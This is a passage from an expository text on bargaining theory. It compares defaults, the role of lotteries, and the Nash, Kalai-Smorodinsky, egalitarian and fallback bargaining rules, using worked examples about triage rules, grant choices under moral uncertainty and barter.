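Greaves and Cotton-Barratt extend this result to other defaults. They draw a straight line through the two options on a graph of the parties' utilities, then lengthen or shorten it so that each party gets its default utility at one end. They then find the random dictator point for the new endpoints. If that point lies between the two original options, it is the Nash solution. If it lies beyond one of them, that option is the solution.

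Suppose rules A and B are the only options and the default is present practice, (4, 1). Utilities add up to 10 everywhere on the line through A and B, and the points on it that are at least as good as the default for both sides run from (9, 1) to (4, 6). With equal weights, the solution is the midpoint, (6.5, 3.5), which means adopting A with probability 0.65. Under the anti-utopia default, that probability would be 0.5.

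This method also shows how a party with a weight of 1 per cent can decide the outcome alone. Suppose the first group has 99 per cent of the weight, and a breakdown would be worth −1,000 to it and 0 to the second group. The line now runs from (10, 0) to (−1,000, 1,010). At the random dictator point, the first group's utility is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1. This point is just past rule B, where the first group's utility is 0, so B wins. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real defaults are ever this lopsided.

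A good compromise option changes the result. In the earlier case with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the anti-utopia point is (0, 0), and the compromise wins whenever both weights are between 0.3 and 0.7.

Those limits come from weighing one party's gain against the other's loss. If some probability shifts from the middle option to the first party's favourite, the second party loses 0.7 for every 0.3 the first gains. Both start with a gain of 0.7, so the shift is worthwhile only if 0.3 × w₁ is greater than 0.7 × w₂, which requires w₁ to be above 0.7. The same reasoning applies to the second party.

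More generally, a compromise worth c to both parties, where c is above 0.5, wins when both weights are between 1 − c and c. If a compromise is worth less than 0.5 to each party, both are better off with a coin toss.

### An option that nobody wants

The anti-utopia point depends on the worst options on the list, including ones that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and has four applications. He divides his credence between two versions of utilitarianism, one in which all sentient animals matter morally and one in which only humans do.

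| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease, with some harm to animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The all-species theory ranks the migraine research far below every other option, and the humans-only theory ranks it joint last with the leaflets, so Abdullah should presumably decide as if he had never received it.

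Whether he does depends on which options he uses to calculate the default. The anti-utopia point is (−50, 0) if he uses all four applications and (10, 0) if he uses only the three undominated ones, those for which no alternative is better by one theory and at least as good by the other. With equal weights, the products of the gains are as follows.

| Application | Default (−50, 0) | Default (10, 0) |
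|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 60 × 10 = 600 | 0 × 10 = 0 |
| Leaflets | 70 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 0 = 0 |
| Disease eradication | 65 × 9 = 585 | 5 × 9 = 45 |
| Migraine research | 0 × 0 = 0 | below the default |

Cash transfers win under the default (−50, 0), and disease eradication wins under (10, 0). No lottery does better in either case. Including migraine research as an option has changed Abdullah's decision, although neither theory would ever choose it.

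The change hurts the all-species theory, which opposes the research. When its default is −50, it gains 60 from cash transfers and 65 from disease eradication, so choosing cash loses it about 8 per cent of the larger gain. Choosing disease eradication over cash loses the humans-only theory 10 per cent of its gain, so cash transfers win. When the default is 10, the all-species theory gains nothing from cash transfers, so it will always reject them in favour of a better option.

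When the default is calculated over all the options, the outcome also depends on the value the all-species theory assigns to the research. Disease eradication would still win if that value were above −30, and cash transfers would win if it were below −40. Between those values, the solution is a lottery between the two.

If the parties were people who could nominate options, they could exploit this. A supporter of cash transfers could propose an option the other side dreads, without intending to adopt it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the effect as a reason to calculate the default using only undominated options.

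Their remedy works against options nobody wants, but not against an option one party slightly prefers. Suppose the migraine research were worth 11 to the humans-only theory instead of 0. It would score highest under that theory, by one point, and so would be undominated. The default would be (−50, 0) even under the stricter calculation, and cash transfers would win again.

The averaging method that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare with bargaining has a similar weakness. One version rescales each theory's numbers so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. Without the migraine research, each theory's gap is 10 points, and disease eradication scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 while cash transfers score 0 + 1 = 1. Adding the research widens the all-species theory's gap to 70 points. Cash transfers then score about 1.86 and disease eradication about 1.83, so cash transfers move into the lead.

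Averaging can use the same remedy of measuring the gap over undominated options, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt rate the two approaches as roughly equal on this point. They at first tentatively preferred averaging overall, but in the abstract of the version published in 2024 they call the comparison an open question.

### The random dictator as a default

A random dictator rule picks one stakeholder to decide alone, with each stakeholder's chance equal to its weight. With equal weights, this is the coin toss between A and B. As a default, it gives each stakeholder a share of the chance to decide, just as a default for dividing a budget gives each a share of the money. Some voting schemes also use such a lottery when voters fail to agree.

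When the lottery is only a default, the stakeholders can avoid it by agreeing on another option. Both groups prefer C to the coin toss, so they can agree on C. If W is the best compromise available, no agreement is better for both groups than the toss, and the service has to carry it out. The same is true when there are only two options and the parties want opposite ones, because every lottery that is better for one party is worse for the other.

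The lottery depends only on the stakeholders' favourites, so adding a terrible option doesn't change it. In Abdullah's case, it gives an even chance of leaflets or cash transfers and is worth (15, 5), with or without the migraine research. The Nash solution from that default is disease eradication with probability 7/9 and leaflets with probability 2/9, worth about (16.1, 7).

This result is better for the all-species theory than either result from the anti-utopia point. The theory is in a strong position because cash transfers, its rival's favourite, are also worth 10 to it, while the theory's own favourite is worth nothing to the rival. A random dictator gives each party an equal chance of choosing, but it helps a party whose favourite is of no use to the others. It would help a party even more if that party's favourite harmed the others.

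With a random dictator default, unequal weights count twice, first in the lottery and then in the Nash product. Suppose the first group of patients is larger and has a weight of 0.75. With the default at (0, 0), the weighted Nash solution for A, B and C is worth (7.5, 3.75). The random dictator default is worth (7.5, 2.5), and the solution from that default is worth about (8.1, 2.8), which is better for the larger group. Using the weights in the lottery but not in the product gives about (7.9, 3.1), so a designer who wants weights to count only once has to choose between the lottery and the product.

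Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that the lottery is not well defined when a party has more than one favourite. Suppose the first group were equally happy with A and with another rule worth (10, 5). The second group's default would be 5 if the lottery used A and 7.5 if it used the other rule. Using whichever favourite is better for the others seems reasonable, but with three or more parties, the others may disagree about which that is.

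### Threats

The defaults so far don't depend on what the parties might do to one another. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to negotiations in which threats play a role.

Suppose the default for the triage bargain is present practice, so the solution is worth about (6.67, 5). The second group then threatens to boycott the service if the talks fail. A boycott would leave both groups with 0, so the second group would lose 1 point compared with present practice and the first group would lose 4. But if the threat moves the default to (0, 0), the solution becomes C, worth 6 to each group, and the second group gains a point.

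If both parties can make threats, Nash's model has each first commit to what it will do if there is no agreement. These commitments determine the default, and the Nash solution then determines the result. The threat point is the default at which neither party could get a better result by changing its own commitment. Nash proved that with two parties there is always exactly one such point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* suggests that his proof that a threat point exists extends to larger groups, but that these groups may have more than one.

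In an earlier paper with the same title, Nash (1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a game. The 1953 version adds two axioms about the parties' possible actions. The first is that a party can't benefit from losing some of the actions it could take if negotiations break down. The second is that, for each party, limiting both sides to some pair of actions, one for each side, would leave that party no better off. Together with versions of Nash's earlier axioms, these lead to the Nash solution with the threat point as its default.

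A party can end up worse off under this solution than if nobody had negotiated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives an example in which the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and each cell shows their utilities in that order.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | (4, 4) | (2, 5) | (−4, 2) |
| Bottom | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−3, 2) |

If each player acts in its own interest, the first player chooses Bottom, which is better for it whatever the second does. The second player's best reply is Middle, and they get (3, 3). If (3, 3) is the default, the Nash solution is (4, 4).

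The second player can do better by threatening to choose Right. The first player's best response is still Bottom, so the threat point is (−3, 2). Compared with (3, 3), carrying out the threat would lower the second player's payoff by 1 and the first player's by 6. The Nash solution is now a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of (2, 5) and a 25 per cent chance of (4, 4), with expected payoffs of (2.5, 4.75). The first player has "agreed" to an outcome that gives it less than the 3 it would have had without bargaining.

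This may correctly predict what ruthless negotiators would settle for, provided they can commit to their threats. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* doubts that people usually can. If the talks failed, the second player would have to choose Right and get 2, when Middle would give it 3. The paper also argues that rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that if they do refuse, a threat shouldn't be the baseline for measuring gains. But it concedes that the line between extortion and fair trade depends on which default one chooses.

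An alternative default is the outcome when everyone acts in their own interests, which is (3, 3) in the example. With three or more parties, however, some may do better by making a separate deal. In another example from the same paper, independent action gives three players (5, 5, 15). An agreement worth (6, 6, 17) would be better for all of them, but the first two can get 8 each by making a deal with each other, which leaves the third with 5. No agreement gives the first two at least 8 each and the third at least 15. So any agreement that gives every player at least their default payoff will give the first two a reason to leave.

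Ray and Vohra (2024) handle threats by subgroups differently, using what a subgroup could get by itself to limit which agreements are possible. Their solution still maximises the product of gains over the disagreement point. A subgroup's ability to leave therefore protects its members without changing the point from which the formula measures their gains.

Patients on a waiting list can't leave to form another health service, and most have no threat to make. A designer using the threat point would have to decide what each group could do to the other. The result would favour patients who have good lawyers or doctors willing to strike for them, though neither is a reason to treat someone first.

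### Tests for a fair default

These cases suggest four tests for a default that is meant to be fair.

- **Equal treatment.** If two stakeholders exchanged preferences and weights, they should exchange defaults too. Present practice fails this test in the triage example.
- **No reward for threats.** A stakeholder shouldn't get a better result by being able or willing to make a breakdown worse for others.
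- **No dependence on bad options.** Adding an option that nobody would choose shouldn't change the default.
- **Ability to be carried out.** The decision-maker should be able to put the default into effect if the stakeholders reject every agreement.

The last test matters because a bargain can fail even when software conducts it. The stakeholders may reject the result, or the designers may find that they estimated the utilities badly. A health service still has to treat patients the next morning, and it can't do that with a default specified only as the utilities (0, 0).

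| Default | Equal treatment | No reward for threats | No dependence on bad options | Can be carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | Only if it already treats the parties equally | Yes, if nobody can alter it to gain an advantage | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-utopia point, all options | Yes | Not if parties can nominate options | No | Usually not |
| Anti-utopia point, undominated options | Yes | Not if parties can nominate options | Yes, if nobody wants them | Usually not |
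| Random dictator | Yes, in proportion to weight | Yes, unless a party's favourite harms the others | Yes | Yes, if a lottery is acceptable |
| Threat point | Only if the parties have equal power | No | No, since it depends on harmful actions | Only if the parties would keep their word |

The random dictator does best on these tests, but the reservations in its row are serious. Stakeholders may want to harm one another, and institutions may refuse to decide by chance.

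The anti-utopia point does worse mainly because nobody can carry it out. That matters less if the designer only needs a reference point for comparing options and has a separate plan for what to do if the stakeholders reject the result. The health service could, for example, measure gains from (0, 0) and keep its present practice until the new rule is ready. Present practice then wouldn't give the first group an advantage in the choice of the new rule.

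## Bargaining solutions when one option must be chosen and chance is ruled out

With present practice (Q) as the default, the Nash solution for the triage rules was a lottery that adopts C with probability 5/6 and A with probability 1/6. A health service that refuses to choose its rule by lottery has to adopt A, B or C or keep Q. C is the only new rule that both groups prefer to Q, so the service adopts C, and the first group loses the advantage that present practice gave it.

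Ruling out chance makes that case simpler, but it also removes a support that Nash's theory relies on to produce a single answer.

### What lotteries do in Nash's theory

Nash relied on lotteries to make the feasible set convex, and he accepted that a fair bargain might use a lottery to determine which party gains.

The product rule can work without lotteries, since any finite list of options has a largest product, but several options may share it. Nash writes, "Convexity makes it unique." Suppose the health service considers C alongside milder versions of A and B, worth (9, 4) and (4, 9). All three have a product of 36. If lotteries are allowed, a coin toss between the milder versions is worth (6.5, 6.5), for a higher product of 42.25.

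Lotteries break every tie of this kind. If two options worth (a, b) and (c, d) have the same product p, a coin toss between them has the product

(a + c)/2 × (b + d)/2 = (2p + ad + bc)/4.

Multiplying ad by bc gives p², so ad + bc is at least 2p, and it equals 2p only if each party values the two options equally. Otherwise, the coin toss has a larger product than either option.

Nash's proof also relies on convexity when it rescales the winner to (1, 1) and shows that every other outcome totals at most 2. That step worked for C, but it fails for W. Dividing both columns by 4 moves W to (1, 1) and A to (2.5, 0), which totals 2.5. If lotteries were allowed, W couldn't be the winner, because mixing in a small chance of A would raise the product. Without lotteries, W has the largest product, but the proof no longer shows that it is the only fair choice.

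### Bill and Jack's nine objects

Nash illustrated his theory with a problem about indivisible things. Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money, so they can only barter. If they don't agree, each keeps what he has.

| Object | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
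| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Each of the nine objects either changes hands or stays with its owner, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible outcomes, including no trade. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in return for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 20 − 8 = 12 and Jack gains 9 − 4 = 5, so the product of their gains is 60.

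Giving Jack the ball is the least obvious part of the deal, because Bill assigns it a higher number than Jack does. Those numbers can't be compared, since they are on separate scales. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 for him and 4 for Jack. Handing it over lowers Bill's gain by a seventh and raises Jack's by a quarter, so the product of their gains rises from 56 to 60.

Nash allowed lotteries over trades, but with the numbers in his example, no lottery does better than the best single trade. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011), which examines the barter problem using definite trades only, points out that several trades may then share the largest product. A small change to Nash's table can produce such a tie. If the ball were worth 2/3 to Jack instead of 1, the trade would have a product of 56 with or without it. Bill would prefer to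 keep the ball and Jack would prefer to have it, and the formula would give no basis for choosing between the two trades. With lotteries, they could toss a coin for the ball, which would raise the product to about 56.3.

### Two opposed options

Suppose the health service has only rules A and B, worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) to the two parties, and the default is (0, 0). No method that treats both parties and both options alike can select just one of the rules.

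This is because swapping the two groups' utilities turns A into (0, 10) and B into (10, 0), which leaves the list of available utility pairs unchanged. A procedure that uses only this list must therefore choose the same pair of utilities as before. But a procedure that treats the groups alike must swap the two utilities in the pair it chooses. A procedure can meet both requirements only by choosing an option that gives both groups the same utility, and neither A nor B does.

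By scale invariance, the same result holds for any two opposed options when each is worth 0 to the party that dislikes it. For example, if B were worth only 1 to the second group, multiplying that group's column by ten would restore the original problem. Giving one group more weight in the Nash product doesn't help either, because A and B each leave one group with no gain, and any positive power of 0 is 0. The weights became the probabilities of A and B when lotteries were available, but they have no effect on this choice without lotteries.

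Theorists usually respond by letting a solution name several options. In their survey *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2020) show that Nash's symmetry axiom then separates into two requirements for symmetrical problems. These are anonymity, which requires the mirror image of any winning option to win too, and equity, which requires every winning option to give the parties equal gains. Naming both A and B satisfies anonymity but not equity, and the health service would still need some outside reason, such as cost, to choose one of them as its triage rule.

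Adding W to the list produces a winner, because its product is 16 and the others' are 0. But W is worth 4 to each group, and the coin toss that the service has ruled out is worth 5. This is the reverse of what happens in the standard theory. According to *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, the Nash solution and its main rival are both better for the parties, judged before the draw, than a coin toss to decide who gets their favourite.

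A much worse compromise than W would also win. An option worth 0.1 to each group has a product of 0.01, while A and B each have a product of 0. This happens because the anti-utopia default sets the losing group's gain from A or B at exactly zero, and in a product of gains, any improvement on zero counts as an infinite percentage increase.

Conley and Wilkie (1989), in *The Bargaining Problem Without Convexity*, give a reason to rule out lotteries despite these drawbacks. They argue that people end up with the outcomes of lotteries, not the lotteries themselves. They imagine two free people who toss a fair coin to decide which of them will be the other's slave. Both may prefer the toss to staying free, and it gives them equal prospects, but the society it produces is not egalitarian. The loser also has a strong reason to break the agreement, so it needs a binding contract. A health service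 can hold patients to the result of a draw, but it may still want a rule that it can justify to the losers on grounds other than chance.

### Three rules and one list

When some options benefit both parties, the Nash product has two main alternatives. The egalitarian rule maximises the smallest gain over the default. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides each party's gain by the largest gain any listed option would give that party, then maximises the smallest of these shares.

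The usual definitions of these two rules require exactly equal gains or exactly equal shares. Xu and Yoshihara point out that a finite list may contain no such option, especially if it is short. Maximising the smallest gain or share avoids this problem.

Suppose three options are worth (8, 3), (5, 4.5) and (1, 9) to two parties, and the default is worth (0, 0). The first party can gain at most 8, and the second at most 9.

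| Option | Product of gains | Smallest gain | Smallest share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 3) | **24** | 3 | 3/9 ≈ 0.33 |
| (5, 4.5) | 22.5 | **4.5** | 4.5/9 = **0.50** |
| (1, 9) | 9 | 1 | 1/8 ≈ 0.13 |

The Nash rule chooses (8, 3) and the other two choose (5, 4.5).

If (1, 9), which none of the rules chose, is withdrawn, the Nash and egalitarian rules keep their winners because the remaining options' products and smallest gains stay the same. But the second party's best available gain falls from 9 to 4.5, so its gain of 3 from (8, 3) rises from a third of that best gain to two thirds. The smallest shares are now 0.67 for (8, 3) and 0.625 for (5, 4.5), so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule switches to (8, 3).

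The rationale for the switch is that, while (1, 9) is available, the second party can say it has already given up a great deal by accepting 4.5. But the rule also gives that party a reason to keep (1, 9) on the list even if nobody expects to adopt it, because listing it raises the party's result from 3 to 4.5.

The Nash rule avoids this only because the default is fixed at (0, 0). Suppose the designer instead sets the default at the anti-utopia point, which combines each party's worst payoff on the list. With three options, the default is (1, 3), the products of the parties' gains are 0, 6 and 0, and (5, 4.5) wins. Without (1, 9), the default becomes (5, 3), and the two remaining options tie at 0 because each leaves one party with no gain.

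### Justifying the product without lotteries

Without lotteries, Nash's axioms do not single out one option, so later theorists have had to change either the axioms or the kind of solution they seek.

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) look for a way to rank all possible states of society. They assume that one state, the origin, is among the worst for everyone. They prove that ranking states by the product of people's gains over the origin meets their criteria for a reasonable ranking. A ranking works on a list of any length and allows ties.

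Unlike the anti-utopia point, the origin is an actual state that is terrible for everyone, such as having no health service at all. If this state is worth −20 to each group, A and B each have a product of 30 × 20 = 600. W now loses to both favourites with 24 × 24 = 576, whereas C still wins with 26 × 26 = 676. W falls behind A and B once the origin is more than 8 points below the old zero for both groups. A low enough origin therefore prevents a nearly worthless compromise like W from winning, but A and B then tie for first.

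Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, gives axioms for the Nash solution that apply even when every problem is a finite list of options, and the solution may select more than one. Xu and Yoshihara state the independence axiom for this setting: if some options are removed and at least one winner remains, the remaining winners are exactly the winners of the shorter list. So if C, (9, 4) and (4, 9) tie and the service withdraws (9, 4), it must still treat the other two as tied.

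In another paper, Mariotti replaces the independence axiom with a principle of justice named after Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this principle, one option is worse than another if it gives everyone less, or would if some people swapped places. Mariotti shows that this principle and scale invariance together lead to the Nash solution, and that this result depends much less than Nash's on which sets of options the theory has to cover.

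In the three-option example, swapping the parties' places turns (5, 4.5) into (4.5, 5), which is worse than (8, 3) for the first party but better for the second. But scale invariance lets us multiply the second party's column by 1.7, which turns the two options into (8, 5.1) and (5, 7.65). Swapping places in the latter gives (7.65, 5), which is worse than (8, 5.1) for both parties, so the principle rules out (5, 4.5).

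More generally, let the options be (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂), with all gains positive, and multiply the second party's column by k. After a swap, the second option is worth (ky₂, y₁), compared with (x₁, kx₂) for the first. For it to be no better for either party, k must be at most x₁/y₂ and at least y₁/x₂. There is such a k exactly when

y₁/x₂ ≤ x₁/y₂, or y₁y₂ ≤ x₁x₂.

An option with a smaller product therefore loses at some scale, and by scale invariance it must lose at every scale. The argument does not require mixing two options, so it works without lotteries.

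The argument depends heavily on how the parties' points are scaled. Imagining two people swapping places is a persuasive test of fairness if the numbers measure how well off each would be. In the example, the argument works only if the multiplier is between 1.67 and 1.78. If the service had good evidence that one point meant the same to both parties, the right multiplier would be 1, and the principle would not rank (8, 3) against (5, 4.5). Mariotti's result is most convincing when nobody has any basis for comparing one party's points with the other's.

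In 1997, Lin Zhou kept a single answer by giving up symmetry, and showed that a solution with Nash's other main properties must choose from the options with the largest weighted product. The weights can favour one party, and the solution needs a rule for breaking ties. Conley and Wilkie point out that no method of picking one winner from the tied options can satisfy symmetry. Any such method also violates continuity, the requirement that small changes in the problem shouldn't cause large changes in the result.

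Conley and Wilkie's proposal, the Nash extension, starts with the Nash solution that would result if lotteries were allowed. It draws a straight line from the default to that solution and selects the farthest point on the line that the parties can reach without a lottery. Conley and Wilkie replace the independence axiom with "ethical monotonicity", which requires that no party end up better off when some options disappear but lotteries over the remaining options could still produce the original lottery solution.

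For (8, 3), (5, 4.5) and (1, 9), the lottery solution adopts (8, 3) about 68 per cent of the time and (1, 9) otherwise, which gives the parties about (5.75, 4.93) on average. The farthest point they can reach without a lottery on the line from (0, 0) to that point is about (5, 4.29). This isn't one of the three options, but Conley and Wilkie assume that parties can throw utility away, which would let the parties reach it by adopting (5, 4.5) and making the second party slightly worse off. A health service would have no reason to do that and would adopt (5, 4.5).

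The Nash extension therefore selects a different option from the Nash product, even though both start from Nash's theory. Someone who likes the product for the compromises it produces when lotteries are available has some reason to prefer (5, 4.5), which gives both parties payoffs closer to the lottery compromise, but a person who accepts Mariotti's principle would choose (8, 3).

Free disposal of utility also makes the Nash extension continuous. But a rule that must name one of a few options has to switch abruptly between them at some point as the utilities change, unless it ignores the utilities. Raising the second party's value for the middle option from 4.5 to 4.9 would raise that option's product to 24.5, and the Nash rule would then choose it over (8, 3). If a system has estimated the utilities from survey answers, an error of 0.4 could easily occur, and it would change the second party's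 result by nearly two points.

### When a new option makes someone worse off

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's independence axiom with a monotonicity condition, under which enlarging the set of possibilities never harms anyone as long as each party's best available gain stays the same. Conley and Wilkie show that Kalai and Smorodinsky's theorem still holds without convexity if the parties can throw utility away and Pareto optimality is weakened to rule out only options that some alternative would improve on for everyone. A similar result holds for the egalitarian rule.

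The condition fails on a finite list of options. Nagahisa and Tanaka (2002), in *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化* ("An axiomatisation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution"), give an example with a default of (0, 0) and options worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule chooses (1, 2). Adding an option worth (1.5, 1.5) leaves each party's best gain at 3, but the rule now chooses the new option, and the second party's gain falls from 2 to 1.5. The egalitarian rule and the Nash product make the same switch.

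If the parties could throw utility away, the standard egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would start at (1, 1) instead of (1, 2), and adding the new option would then help both parties. But the second party would avoid a later loss only because it started with one point less, which benefits nobody. With real options, it seems better to give up the condition than to insist on (1, 1).

Nagahisa and Tanaka weaken the condition instead. Their version concerns the lowest utility each party gets from any of the options the rule names. These lowest utilities must all rise when options are added, provided that the parties' best gains stay the same and some option on the longer list gives every party more than its previous lowest utility. In the example, (1.5, 1.5) is not better than (1, 2) for both parties, so the new condition allows the switch. They prove that the finite Kalai-Smorodinsky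 rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with symmetry, scale invariance, continuity and a weak independence axiom. The independence axiom applies only when the parties' best gains stay the same, so it doesn't forbid the change that followed the withdrawal of (1, 9).

The rule Nagahisa and Tanaka obtain is flawed because it can select an option even when another is better for one group and no worse for the other. Suppose the best available gain is 10 for each group and the service is considering W, worth (4, 4), and an improved version worth (4, 7). The smallest share is 0.4 in both cases, so the rule selects both. Nagahisa and Tanaka prove that no solution can satisfy their five axioms and also exclude options like W.

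When the smallest shares under two options are equal, a health service can compare the next smallest. Nagahisa and Tanaka note that an earlier solution by Imai works this way and satisfies Pareto optimality but not continuity. The lack of continuity seems a minor drawback, since a service that must adopt one rule has to accept sudden switches anyway.

*Proportional Nash solutions* uses the same Kalai-Smorodinsky idea to exclude some of the options that tie for the largest product under the Nash rule. For example, if the only options are C, (9, 4) and (4, 9), their smallest shares are 6/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so comparing shares would leave C.

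### Why the rules agree on two options

With two parties and two options, the Nash and finite Kalai-Smorodinsky rules always give the same result. If one option is better for both parties, both rules choose it. Otherwise, suppose the first party prefers the option with gains (x₁, x₂) and the second prefers the one with gains (y₁, y₂), all measured from the same default. The parties' best available gains are then x₁ and y₂.

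Under (x₁, x₂), the first party gets its best gain and the second gets the fraction x₂/y₂ of its own, so the smallest share is x₂/y₂. Under (y₁, y₂), the smallest share is y₁/x₁. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule therefore prefers (x₁, x₂) when

x₂/y₂ > y₁/x₁.

Multiplying both sides by x₁y₂ gives x₁x₂ > y₁y₂, which is the Nash rule's test. If the two sides are equal, the options tie under both rules.

For (8, 3) and (5, 4.5), the shares of 0.67 and 0.625 are the products 24 and 22.5 divided by 8 × 4.5 = 36. This is also why the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gave the same choice as Nash's after (1, 9) dropped out. Someone who used the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to compare options two at a time would get the Nash ranking, and never the result the rule gives for all three together.

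The agreement doesn't extend to three parties. If two options are worth (10, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 10), the products are 250 and 400, but the smallest shares are 0.5 and 0.4. The Nash rule selects the second option, which requires a larger sacrifice from one party, because the other two gain.

With two stakeholders and two options, a designer does not need to choose between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. The default matters far more because it determines the gains that both rules use.

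### Which rules compare people

Doubling the second party's column turns the three options into (8, 6), (5, 9) and (1, 18). The Nash products double and the shares stay the same, so the rules based on them still choose the same options. The smallest gains become 6, 5 and 1, so the egalitarian rule switches from the option that was originally (5, 4.5) to the one that was (8, 3). Sums of utilities also depend on the scale.

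| Rule | Choice from all three | After withdrawing (1, 9) | After doubling the second column | Needs a common unit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | (8, 3) | No |
| Finite Kalai-Smorodinsky | (5, 4.5) | (8, 3) | (5, 4.5) | No |
| Egalitarian | (5, 4.5) | (5, 4.5) | (8, 3) | Yes |

The egalitarian rule requires comparing the sizes of different parties' gains, but not how well off the parties were to begin with. Adding the same number to a party's value for the default and for every option leaves its gains unchanged.

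The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule needs no common unit because it scales each party's gains so that the best gain available to that party on the list counts as 1. This helps when nobody can compare the parties' gains, but it ignores real differences in how much they stand to gain. If one group of patients could gain years of life and another only a shorter wait for a minor operation, the rule would treat their best outcomes as equally valuable. The Nash product ignores the same difference. A health service that knows how much is at stake for each group would discard its most important evidence by using either rule. It could use that evidence with the egalitarian rule or a weighted sum.

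All these rules need more than a ranking from each stakeholder, because they depend on how far (5, 4.5) falls short of each party's favourite. A designer who knows only the order of their preferences can't calculate a product or a share. The usual way to measure the shortfall is to ask about lotteries. A service can ask patients to imagine lotteries even if it would never hold one, but their answers may be unreliable.

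## Finding a compromise from rankings alone

A patient who struggles to compare imaginary lotteries over triage rules can probably still say which rule she prefers. *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024) observes that most negotiating software requires a utility function from each party, which people find hard to supply. Researchers generally assume that rankings are easier to elicit. Designers who have only rankings often convert them into utilities by adding assumptions, but some bargaining rules use the rankings directly.

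In the triage example, the two groups rank the rules like this.

| Place | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | C | C |
| 3 | Q | Q |
| 4 | B | A |

These rankings don't show how strongly each group prefers one option to another. They would be the same if C were worth (4.1, 1.1) instead of (6, 6), which would make it barely better than present practice for either group. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike.

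Having few options makes it easier to find a compromise from rankings alone, although it made the Nash solution harder to justify. When two parties bargain over a continuous range of outcomes, as in Nash's setting, the only rules that ignore the strength of preferences are those that let one party dictate and the rule that the parties never agree. Lloyd Shapley published this result in 1969, and Kıbrıs and Sertel (2007) cite it in *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives*. With a finite list of options, many other rules also ignore the strength of preferences.

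### Lowering both demands together

The best-known of these rules is fallback bargaining. At first, each party accepts only its favourite option. If the favourites differ, each party also accepts its second choice, then its third, and so on until there is an option they all accept. In the triage example, each group accepts either A or B in the first round, and C wins in the second because all the groups accept it.

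Brams and Kilgour call this rule fallback bargaining in their 2001 paper *Fallback Bargaining*, and Kıbrıs and Sertel call it the unanimity compromise. With two parties, it is the same as Bucklin voting.

Suppose there are five options, numbered 1 to 5, and the parties rank them in opposite orders.

| Round | First party accepts | Second party accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | none |
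| 2 | 1, 2 | 5, 4 | none |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 3 |

When two parties rank three options in opposite orders, the middle option wins. With four options in opposite orders, one party accepts options 1 and 2 by the second round and the other accepts 4 and 3, so they have none in common. In the third round, the first party also accepts 3 and the second also accepts 2, so options 2 and 3 tie.

With two parties, at most two options can tie, provided neither party is indifferent between any of the options. This is because each party adds one option per round, and at least one of them must have just added any option that both now accept.

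Another way to find the winner is to give each option a score from each party, equal to the number of options that party ranks below it, and choose the option whose lower score is highest. When two parties rank four options in opposite orders, the scores are (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), so the lower scores are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Adding the two scores, a method called the Borda count, wouldn't produce a compromise because it selects every option when none is better than another for both parties (de Clippel and Eliaz, *Reason-Based Choice*, 2009). In the example with four options, each total is 3.

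Once two parties each accept more than half the options, they must have at least one in common, so neither ends up with an option far below the middle of its ranking. The winner is at worst a party's second choice out of three, or its third out of four or five. With two options, this guarantees nothing, because a party's second choice is also its last.

Fallback bargaining needs no utilities, but it still compares people, because it treats a drop of one place in anyone's ranking as an equal sacrifice. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by "Multimatum"*, defend such comparisons as pragmatic, noting that people who design school admissions already judge their systems by how many pupils get their first, second or third choice. They don't claim to have solved the ethical problem of comparing one person's gains with another's.

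The comparison can be badly wrong because the rankings show that each group prefers the compromise to its rival's favourite, but not by how much. Fallback bargaining would therefore choose even a nearly worthless compromise over A and B, as the Nash product did when chance was ruled out.

### Options below the default

When the list includes the default, fallback bargaining treats it like any other option, so it can produce an agreement that one party would rather reject.

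Kıbrıs and Sertel give an example in which the first party ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, with the default last. The second ranks them 5, default, 4, 3, 2, 1. The parties first agree in the fourth round, on options 3 and 4, but the second party prefers the default to both.

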